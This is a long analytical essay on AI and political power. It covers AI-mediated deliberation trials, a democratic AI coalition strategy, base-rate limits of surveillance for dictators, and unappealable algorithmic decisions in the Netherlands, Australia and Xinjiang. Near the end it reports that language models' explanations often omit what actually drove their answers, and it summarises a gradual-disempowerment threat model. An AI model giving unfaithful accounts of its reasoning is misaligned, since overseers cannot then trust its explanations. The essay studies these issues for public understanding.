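To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators got some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the experiment did not include professional mediators. The machine also worked in seconds, while people took minutes, which may matter more if a whole country is to take part.

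Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group of five split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in about one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together. But people also converged when a human mediator's statement had won, so the private method of mediation may have contributed more to the agreement than the AI did.

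Minority opinions got at least proportional weight in the statements, despite the common worry that such a system will favour the majority. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions carried a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Even so, people's views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts. However, the assembly had no expert testimony, which real ones include, and the machine cannot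 check facts, so misinformed people could agree on a misinformed statement. *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025), a letter to *Science*, adds that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, even though its designers chose how to train it and count the votes.

That objection becomes serious if a government runs the machine. In the asylum result, a minority became a majority. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay on the system, explains that the machine's operators could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. A ruler could presumably change it to favour himself. People must also give the machine their honest political opinions in writing so that it can predict what each of them would support, and secret police could use those records to identify dissenters.

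Later trials have been encouraging but narrower. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The participants produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of each side supported. However, peacebuilders are unusually willing to agree, and the project had no comparison group.

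In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. One of the three discussion topics was whether police should use live face recognition in public. Before the discussion, some participants talked for seven minutes to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, but supplied no arguments. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and others watched an unrelated video. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those after the video, which means an average chatbot group would score higher than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit came mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same language model that powered the chatbot scored the discussions, although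 the researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human ratings.

Some of the gains may not need advanced AI. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people since 2018 have used a Stanford online deliberation platform on which software manages the speaking queue and nudges quiet members. It cites a Finnish trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Governments could therefore hold many more such discussions at lower cost. Whether they would act on the results depends on politics, and in an autocracy the participants could not force the government to act.

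### A coalition of democracies

Amodei does not expect AI to favour freedom on its own, so he proposes that democracies take the lead in developing it. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build powerful systems quickly, and delay rivals' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

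If democracies have the better AI, the result could be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. Democracies could then use their AI to counter propaganda and to give people in autocracies information that their rulers could not block or monitor. Many citizens of a dictatorship may dislike it without realising how many others do. Amodei imagines each of them carrying an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. This depends entirely on the dictator having worse technology, because he controls the networks and can punish people for carrying phones he has banned.

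A race for such a lead could concentrate power even if democracies won it. In Carvalho's scenario, governments worried about foreign rivals and eager for growth give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use it to buy up much of the rest of the economy, and the state draws them into its security services because their products matter to national security. A few firms, mostly in the United States and China, could then cripple a country by refusing it access to their systems. Amodei's plan requires the close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments that Carvalho fears. An "eternal" advantage for any group of states would also be a form of lock-in, however good their initial intentions, whereas MacAskill's viatopia would keep many futures open.

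Supporters of the plan can reply that if democracies hold back and autocracies don't, the first powerful AI may belong to a government that its people cannot vote out. The members of a coalition would also have separate courts and elections, and some of them could object if another began to abuse its position. Amodei says that even a temporary lead might be enough, and in his later essay he names democratic governments and AI companies among the possible abusers of AI. These are fair reasons to prefer that democracies lead, but they give much less assurance that the leaders would share power afterwards, particularly if one member owned most of the computers.

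Carvalho proposes competition policy, to keep any company from dominating the market, and changes to political institutions. Both could be compatible with a coalition. But breaking up a leading AI company would be hardest during the race, when the company's government would most fear falling behind.

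## The case that prediction errors and fear limit what rulers can know

Amodei assumes that AI would work well for a dictator, both in his warning about AI-backed tyranny and in his plan for a coalition of democracies. Some political scientists doubt it. They accept that AI can sort far more information than any secret police force could, but they expect a ruler who relies on it to punish many harmless people, miss some dangerous ones and misjudge what his subjects think of him.

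### Where to set the threshold

Software that looks for dissidents typically gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If the threshold is low, the police catch more plotters but also harass more innocent people whom the system wrongly flags (false positives), and those people may turn against the regime. If it is high, the police harass fewer innocent people but miss more plotters (false negatives). *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) starts from this tradeoff, which it calls the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

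They expect regimes to alternate between two errors, tightening controls at tense moments and loosening them abruptly when people get angry. Their main example is China's covid controls, which Beijing suddenly eased in December 2022 after nationwide protests. But the health codes used in those controls officially sorted people by infection risk, so the episode is only indirect evidence about systems used to find dissidents.

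The dilemma is worst when the base rate, the share of the population that poses a real threat, is low. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If that means it flags 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will catch about ten threats and flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

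Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) writes it in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged person is a threat = (s ÷ q) × odds before the flag

Here s is the share of threats that the system flags, 0.99, and q is the share of innocent people it flags, 0.01. Dividing s by q gives 99, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by 99. Those odds started at about 1 to 100,000, so after a flag they are still only about 1 to 1,000.

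Multiplying the number of people searched by q is a quick way to check whether a search has this problem. The product is 10,000 in the example but far below one for a typical DNA database, so a chance match there is unlikely.

### Checking again

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". The police could run a second check on the people the first one flagged. If it is also 99% accurate, and its errors are independent of the first check's, it will clear 99% of the innocent people still flagged. A third such check would clear 99% of the rest.

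| Number of checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| Three | about 10 | about 1 | 91% |

Each check also misses 1% of the real threats, but after three checks the police would still have identified 9.7 of the ten on average. The trade-off between the two kinds of error remains, but it is small enough that most dictators would accept it. The rarity of dissidents therefore protects them only if the checks make the same mistakes, the checks cost too much, or people change their behaviour to escape them. Cost seems the least likely obstacle, since only about 10,000 people would need the second check and about 110 the third.

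Checks that share the same mistakes could leave many innocent people under suspicion. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 innocent people look guilty on any evidence, perhaps because they are cousins of a known activist, or journalists who phone dissidents. The second check clears nearly all the others, leaving about 595 innocent people under suspicion. The third leaves about 501, and more checks of the same kind will never clear the 500.

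Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this tendency was stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

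Asking one model repeatedly may help even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to a question varied randomly around a typical answer that was often wrong, so averaging them removed the random variation but not the error in the typical answer. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 once the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.

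Combining models can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews work on AI-written software, cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

These results come from exam questions, estimates and computer code, and may not hold for police files. The police can also check a person's messages against his bank payments and then send an informer. These sources should share fewer errors than two models reading the same file. Repeated checks would probably clear many innocent people, though far fewer than 99% of them at each step.

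The base-rate argument is about finding opponents nobody has noticed yet. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a suspect. A regime that wants to follow 200 known activists avoids the base-rate problem because it doesn't have to search a million people for them.

### People and officials who adapt

An accurate system may not stay accurate. Once people learn which words, journeys or friendships attract attention, they avoid them. They use code words, leave their phones at home or meet in person. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The police can retrain the system, but by then people may have changed their habits again.

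But a movement that hides will recruit slowly, because its members can't telephone one another or write plainly. The regime therefore gains something even when it fails to identify them. Evasion can also be a clue, as when two phones are switched off just before their owners meet. And language models can often work out from context what a code word means.

Fear may also deprive AI of examples to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a regime represses people, the less useful information they leave for training its AI. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang tested this by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Because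 users had censored themselves for years, the posts contained few examples of what angry people might say in a crisis. In Yang's simulations, adding more of the same data barely improved the model's accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

That last result gives rulers a partial solution, since they can learn from speech in freer countries, although people in China often discuss politics in a different style from people on Western platforms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Developers now train language models on huge amounts of text from around the world, so a police force that uses one starts with much of the foreign material that Yang had to add. His finding therefore applies less to today's models than to the narrower one he tested. Chinese companies censor the models they offer the public. In Truex's interview *Will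 AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan recalls that the chatbot DeepSeek deleted a conversation about visiting the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up. But the police could presumably obtain a version without those restrictions.

Officials distort information as well. Local party chiefs have reason to hide unrest if their careers depend on calm, or to invent threats if their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may exaggerate how well they work. AI could reduce this problem by sending information directly to the capital. Molly Roberts, another political scientist in Truex's interview, says a government might then depend less on people whose interests differ from its own.

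But officials can also change the facts that the machines record. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes how some Chinese officials met their targets for reducing rural poverty by moving people out of their homes and into city apartments. Even if cameras and databases had recorded every move correctly, Beijing could still have had a false picture of poverty.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace worry most about errors that reinforce themselves. If a regime trains a model on arrest records, its predictions reflect whom the police already distrust. Officers sent to watch those people make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the predictions. In a democracy, the people targeted can protest or go to court, but in an autocracy, officials who share the model's biases may never notice the mistake, and the ruler receives data that reflect his own beliefs.

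This could lead a regime into terrible decisions, but the regime wouldn't necessarily fall. A ruler may safely persecute the wrong minority for decades if that minority is too weak to fight back. He is in danger only if the error makes him overlook people who can remove him.

### What fear hides

Long before computers, rulers had trouble finding out what their subjects thought. Ronald Wintrobe, an economist, called this *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998). A dictator can make people praise him, but he can't tell whether they mean it. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from their praise, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

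The economist Timur Kuran explained how this could end in a sudden revolution. Preference falsification means publicly professing support for a regime that one privately opposes. In his model, set out in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), each person weighs the social rewards of backing the government or the opposition against the discomfort of lying. Nobody expects to decide the outcome alone, so people ignore the benefits of a revolution itself. A person sides openly with the opposition when

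F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

S is the share of the public that he expects to back the opposition, and x is his private view, from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's. F is the reward for siding with the opposition, and f is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as his public position gets closer to his private one. As S rises, even people who only mildly dislike the government start to change sides.

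Suppose a factory has 100 workers who all privately hate the regime. Five would march even if nobody else did, ten more would join if they saw at least six people marching, and the other 85 would join if they saw at least fifteen. Five people march and the rest stay at their benches. But if one of the 85 loses patience and joins the five, the ten follow, and then everyone else does. A ruler who knew what it would take to make 99 of the 100 workers march could still be wrong about whether the whole factory would.

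Kuran uses this to explain why well-informed people have missed revolutions. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, and sixteen months later the Shah fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had privately doubted it would succeed. In December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

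Surveys in China suggest that many people there hide their views. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. In these experiments, some people say how many statements on a harmless list they agree with, and others do the same for a list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the average counts gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without identifying them. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found a smaller gap in China, of 16 to 22 percentage points. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues put support for Vladimir Putin at roughly 80% with lists and 87% with direct questions, so the gap varies a good deal.

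These experiments also show that fear doesn't hide everything. A ruler could use the same method to estimate how many people oppose him without learning their names, if they trusted the survey to be anonymous. AI that listened to private conversations might reveal the names, at least until people learned to be careful at home. It could also show him that five workers were about to march, and arresting one of them in time might stop the revolt even if he knew nothing about the other 95. Fear helps him here because it keeps the workers from seeing how many others agree with them.

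*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine when a ruler's ignorance is dangerous. Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always draws cheers. In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might draw cheers 20% of the time. If the ruler and the opposition hear cheers, both raise their estimate of the chance that he is popular to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler might draw cheers 90% of the time, they raise it only to 43%.

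His next step depends on how repressive his regime is. In a mild one, cheers are convincing enough to discourage the opposition. In a moderately repressive one, he may gamble that the cheers are sincere and keep his security forces at home, as Nicolae Ceaușescu did in Romania in 1989 before he was overthrown and executed. In a very repressive one, the forces are already in place and easy to use, so he sends them out whether or not there is a threat. In this model, the harshest rulers know the least about their subjects but don't need that knowledge to decide whether to use force.

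### When the ruler doesn't mind being wrong

That result supports the most obvious reply to Anastasopoulos and Lian, which is that a regime that does not mind punishing innocent people does not need precision. Guriev and Treisman (2019) note that many twentieth-century dictators killed or imprisoned thousands of people and deliberately publicised their brutality to deter opposition. Such a ruler could imprison everyone the 99% accurate system flags. He would lock up about 1% of the population, and if the system's misses were independent, he would have a 90% chance of catching all ten real threats. A less brutal ruler could have the police read the flagged people's messages or keep them off trains, and many of those wrongly flagged might never find out about the mistake.

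If the police punish loyal and disloyal people alike, obedience offers no protection. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people learn this from false positives and grow resentful. They also think regimes gain much of their power by exaggerating what their surveillance systems can detect, and that people will lose their fear once they have watched those systems fail.

How well this answer works depends on how often the regime scans people. After one scan by the 99% accurate system, an obedient person has a 1% risk of punishment and a real dissident has a 99% risk, so obedience still greatly reduces the risk. But if the regime scans everyone each month and its errors fall on different people at random, an obedient person's risk is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, over a year and about 70% over ten years, so few people would feel that obedience kept them safe.

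If the errors instead fall on the same people every month, a small group suffers whatever it does and has little left to lose, but the other 99% of the population stay safe by obeying. The shared errors that make repeated checks less useful could therefore help a regime keep most people obedient.

False alarms also do not always provoke anger. The European Union uses algorithms to screen air passengers' data. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) measured how acceptable people found the resulting mistakes and reported surprisingly high acceptance. A false alarm at an airport usually does much less harm than an arrest by secret police, so this is weak evidence about dictatorships, but it suggests that people may put up with errors when the harm seems small or happens to somebody else.

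A ruler has more to lose from errors about his own officials, since any of them could be the secret sceptic Caplan feared. Suppose 20 of 2,000 senior officials are sceptics. A 99% accurate system would flag about 20 sceptics and 20 loyalists, and a ruthless dictator might dismiss all 40. The base rate is much less of an obstacle here, but 99% accuracy is much harder to believe, because these officials have spent their careers saying the right things. Repeated purges can also harm the ruler. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* argues that repression gives a dictator more to fear from losing power, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions.

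The reply also assumes that somebody will carry out the punishments. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime can watch people and still fail to control them, because its enforcers can shirk, disobey or defect. If machines replaced those enforcers, the model's assumption that mobilised forces always succeed would become more realistic, and the ruler's ignorance would protect his subjects even less.

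### Evidence that would decide it

Anastasopoulos and Lian would have a much stronger case if independent tests showed that different kinds of evidence, such as messages, payments and informers' reports, usually cast suspicion on the same innocent people. If the errors mostly fell on different people, repeated checks would defeat the base-rate argument. Researchers could test this on fraud or smuggling, where investigators eventually learn who was guilty. Testing it on dissent is harder, because many people don't know whether they would join a revolt until one starts.

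Researchers could repeat Yang's experiment with current language models, using posts from before a crisis to predict what people wrote during it. A large drop in accuracy, even for models trained on foreign text, would show that fear still limits what rulers can know. Researchers could also test whether surveillance makes people hide more by running list experiments in places that had recently installed heavy surveillance and in similar places that had not.

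Comparing people who score just above the threshold with those who score just below it could show whether wrongful punishment leads to resistance. The two groups are much alike, but police visit only the first. If people in that group were more likely to join protests or help dissidents later, the punishment would be causing resistance. If they became quieter, and their neighbours did too, a regime could make many mistakes at little risk to itself. The regime holds the records needed for this comparison, and outsiders would probably see them only after a leak or after its fall, as happened with the Stasi's files.

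## The case that the main danger is unexplained decisions with no appeal

If a regime can make many mistakes at little risk to itself, its victims have little hope of getting them fixed. Some legal scholars see this as the main danger, in democracies as well as dictatorships. They argue that surveillance itself does less harm than the judgements officials make from files that the people concerned cannot see or correct.

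### Why Solove chose Kafka

Solove made this argument in 2001 about the databases that companies and government departments were then building. American judges and journalists usually compared them to Orwell's Big Brother. Solove thought the comparison misled lawmakers because it treats privacy as secrecy and the harm as embarrassment or self-censorship. Most facts in databases are not secret. Few people mind who knows their marital status, job or hobbies, and the marketers who collected such facts mainly wanted to sell things.

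Solove argues that the harm comes when an organisation combines thousands of dull facts into a dossier and busy staff use it to make decisions by a fixed routine. The person concerned doesn't know what the dossier contains, has no part in the decision and can't get anyone to consider his circumstances. This can happen without anyone wishing him ill. In Kafka's *The Trial*, the court has no apparent plan for Josef K. and hardly contacts him after his first hearing.

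Language models have made part of this argument out of date. Solove considered monitoring by computers less invasive than monitoring by people because computers didn't judge what they recorded, but a language model can read a man's messages and report that he is probably disloyal. Orwell's fear therefore applies to databases more than it did in 2001. Kafka's does too, since the man may never learn what the model reported.

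### From a file to a penalty

An invented case shows how ordinary the steps can be:

1. A man stays with his sister for two months and registers his car at her address. The licensing office keeps the address so that it can send him reminders.
2. The benefits agency, which pays part of her rent, obtains the licensing records to look for fraud. Its software finds a second adult at the address and gives her a high risk score.
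3. Her score is above the threshold, so a program stops her payments and demands the past year's money back.
4. She telephones. The clerk can see the score but not the reasons for it. He will get the blame if he clears a fraudster, and nobody will notice if he does nothing for an innocent woman, so he does nothing.
5. She appeals and sends in her payslips. The reviewer confirms that the program followed its rules. Nobody mentions the car, so she never thinks to mention her brother.

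Every record in this story is correct. A right to correct her data would not have helped her, because the mistake was in what the software inferred from it. The agency might not notice the mistake. If it wrongly penalised 1,000 people, 100 appealed, and only 20 guessed the real reason and won, its managers would see that 98% of those penalties had stood.

Officials do defer to software in this way, even when lives are at stake. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports on Lavender, a system that recommended targets to the Israeli military in Gaza. Analysts were supposed to review each target against international law, but according to those reports they spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was a man. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained a welfare risk-scoring model from the city of Rotterdam. The group warns that some agencies may not understand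 the systems they use.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced a childcare allowance in 2005, and the tax office paid it out. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the cabinet had rejected advice to allow exceptions for hardship because it thought an office that handled so many payments had to operate like a machine.

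From 2009 the office applied an "all or nothing" rule. If a parent left out a signature or paid slightly too little of her own share, the office reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. A mother who had received €9,000 and underpaid her share by €100 could owe the full €9,000. The allowance was largest for the poorest families, so they generally owed the most. The government's own lawyer had recommended judging each case on its merits, but the highest administrative court accepted the strict rule.

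After a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud became public in 2013, Dutch politicians demanded more checks. A self-learning model used several dozen indicators to pick out suspect applications for officials to examine. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that the model's designers had built in racial profiling.

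Between 2012 and 2019, the tax office also labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. They lost the right to a repayment plan based on their income and had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments. A random check later found 94% of these labels unjustified by current standards, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had never told the parents the grounds. Some of these parents may still have been at fault, but many could not have answered the accusation, and where nobody had recorded a reason, the office could not have explained it either.

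Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. Their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The same article says that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many removals the debts caused.

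The model only selected whom to check, while people wrote the rule, applied the labels and dismissed the appeals. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, assuming without any supporting figures that about 80% of them were in the wrong.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and a person supplied no better evidence, the software, which did not use a learning model, could divide their annual income by 26 and assume they had earned that amount every fortnight.

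Suppose a student lived on benefits for half the year and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The software spread his annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, so it counted A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which he had earned nothing. It then calculated that he had received too much in benefits. He might need payslips from several years earlier to prove otherwise.

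When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. In its *Report*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before it began.

Some people did win their appeals. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard them ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. A government challenge would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not bring one. The decisions cleared only the winners' own debts, and the software kept producing others by the same method.

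### Xinjiang's policing platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region, including their movements, messages, medical records and utility use. Evidence of what the police did with the platform's output comes from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), a confidential document that exiled Uyghurs leaked to journalists. According to Wikipedia's *China Cables*, the leak was published in November 2019, and the Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication".

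According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 suspicious people in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. (In the English translation, the figures for the prefectures add up to 200 more.) The outcomes were as follows:

| What happened to them | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Not detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
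| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" meant internment camps, which ICIJ's *China Cables* describes as involuntary indoctrination centres under 24-hour guard. Officials took one of the listed measures against 18,485 people, 89% of whom were detained. The bulletin has no category for people officials checked and cleared. Even if officials cleared all 419 people missing from the bulletin's categories, that is under 2% of those flagged.

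The checks turned up plenty of bad data. Some of the people had died or moved away, and some phones or identity documents belonged to somebody else. The party committee told local officials that people who were hard to check were "risks within risks" and ordered them to search harder, rather than treating the errors as a reason to doubt the platform. An error in someone's record could therefore make them look more dangerous.

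Sania and colleagues report that the platform collected its data with advanced computer vision but used simple rules to choose whom to detain. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) adds that early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and that police had orders to follow the platform without question.

Solove's argument explains less here than in the Netherlands or Australia. Officials could use the platform to record who had given money to a mosque or preached without permission. Even if it had made no mistakes and every decision had been explained, officials could still have used it to send people to camps for their religion. The worst wrong was the persecution itself, which the platform let officials carry out very quickly without having to justify each case.

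### AI in China's courts and prisons

Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also describe how AI is used in the rest of China's justice system. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court ordered every court to develop an AI system by 2025, but insisted that AI would only assist and never make rulings.

The technology company iFlyTek built Shanghai's 206 System, which links the records of police, prosecutors and courts. The system weighs more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, and advises on matters such as arrest and bail. Two academics with inside access found that prosecutors told defendants only the system's final recommendation and did not fully disclose its data, model or accuracy, which leaves defence lawyers with little to challenge.

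If another Shanghai system recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, however, he has to give the software's overseers his reasons and send an approval form to a senior official. A busy prosecutor can avoid that work by agreeing with the system. In Shenzhen, a system helps judges draft their judgments, so far only in civil and commercial cases.

Scoring can continue after conviction. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. One prison in Guangzhou used face recognition at roll call to flag inmates who looked angry, and a psychologist then intervened. A supplier advertises software that scores prisoners on how dangerous they are, how vicious they are and how hard they will be to reform.

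Much of this evidence comes from official announcements, state media and sales material, which may exaggerate what the products do. Ryan and colleagues also say that AI worsens existing threats in Chinese justice rather than creating new kinds. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so most defendants had little chance of acquittal before any software arrived.

### How it could last without a tyrant

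No dictator planned the Dutch or Australian schemes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control of institutions without a dictator. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, as Carvalho also argues, because these institutions need human labour.

AI could weaken that need one job at a time. Replacing a worker with AI may save money, and an organisation that refuses to do so may fall behind its competitors. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a state funded by taxes on those companies depends less on everybody else. People might keep their votes but lose most of their influence, even if no AI rebels and nobody seizes power.

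A benefits office could gradually come to depend on software to decide claims. At first, it only sorts the claims, and fifty clerks decide them. The clerks' decisions match the software's sorting so often that the office keeps only ten clerks, and after some years nobody there has ever assessed a claim by hand. By then, other departments use the software's scores too. A minister who wanted to switch it off would have to find a replacement first or stop payments to a million families.

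This is a forecast, as nobody has yet observed the whole process. Voters could insist on a replacement, and AI might make it easier to build one. Human staff can also be unkind, as the Dutch case shows. But they can object, leak documents and testify, and the Dutch and Australian schemes ended partly because people did so.

### Why two of the schemes ended

In March 2017 an adviser inside the Dutch tax office recommended compensating one group of parents, but managers did not act. That August the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised the parents' treatment. Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions until the responsible minister learned in June 2019 that the case against those parents was too weak. The highest administrative court abandoned its earlier position in October, and the cabinet dropped the "all or nothing" rule in December,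 ten years after the tax office adopted it.

The government could no longer defend Robodebt as lawful after November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. Publicly funded lawyers had brought her case. In an earlier test case, the government had cut the claimant's debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method.

The Xinjiang documents came out that same month, but victims there had no independent court or parliament to appeal to. Sania and colleagues found that the platform was still expanding. Of the six systems they studied, officials had formally dismantled only one, an Amsterdam welfare-fraud model that had failed a series of bias audits. Exposure ended these schemes only where someone outside the agency had the power to stop them.

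It also helped that Robodebt's mistake could be understood with simple arithmetic, dividing by 26. A judge would find it much harder to see why a self-learning model had picked out one family. Ending a scheme also does not remove its causes. A second Dutch inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that agencies had shared unsubstantiated risk scores with one another and warned that a similar scandal "could happen again tomorrow".

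Compensating the victims has been difficult too. About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, which would mean at least €600 million in mistaken payments. The government had accepted parents' word that they received no warning letter before their payments stopped. Officials objected from the start that many had received one, but ministers reportedly blocked use of the records that showed this. The ministry replied that it could not know how many parents were wrongly compensated without reassessing every file.

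### Could AI make appeals cheaper?

Language models make it practical to read every file. If a lawyer needs five hours to prepare an objection, 30,000 objections take 150,000 hours, a year's work for about 90 lawyers. A language model could draft each one in minutes and leave the lawyers to check the difficult ones. It could also compare thousands of appeals and find a mistake common to all of them. In the Robodebt scheme, tribunal decisions were not published, which helped to hide such a mistake.

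An investigator could also test a score directly by running a parent's application through the model again with only her nationality changed. If the score fell, the investigator would know that the parent's nationality had counted against her. This is more reliable than asking a language model to explain its own decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models practice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Newer models' explanations may mention such influences more often, but a plausible explanation is still weak evidence of the real reason.

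Neither method works if the agency keeps its model secret, as Shanghai's prosecutors largely do. An agency could also use AI to reject appeals as fast as people file them. An explanation also does little to help someone facing a harsh rule. A Dutch mother who learned that she owed €9,000 because of a missing signature would have understood the decision and still lost in court.

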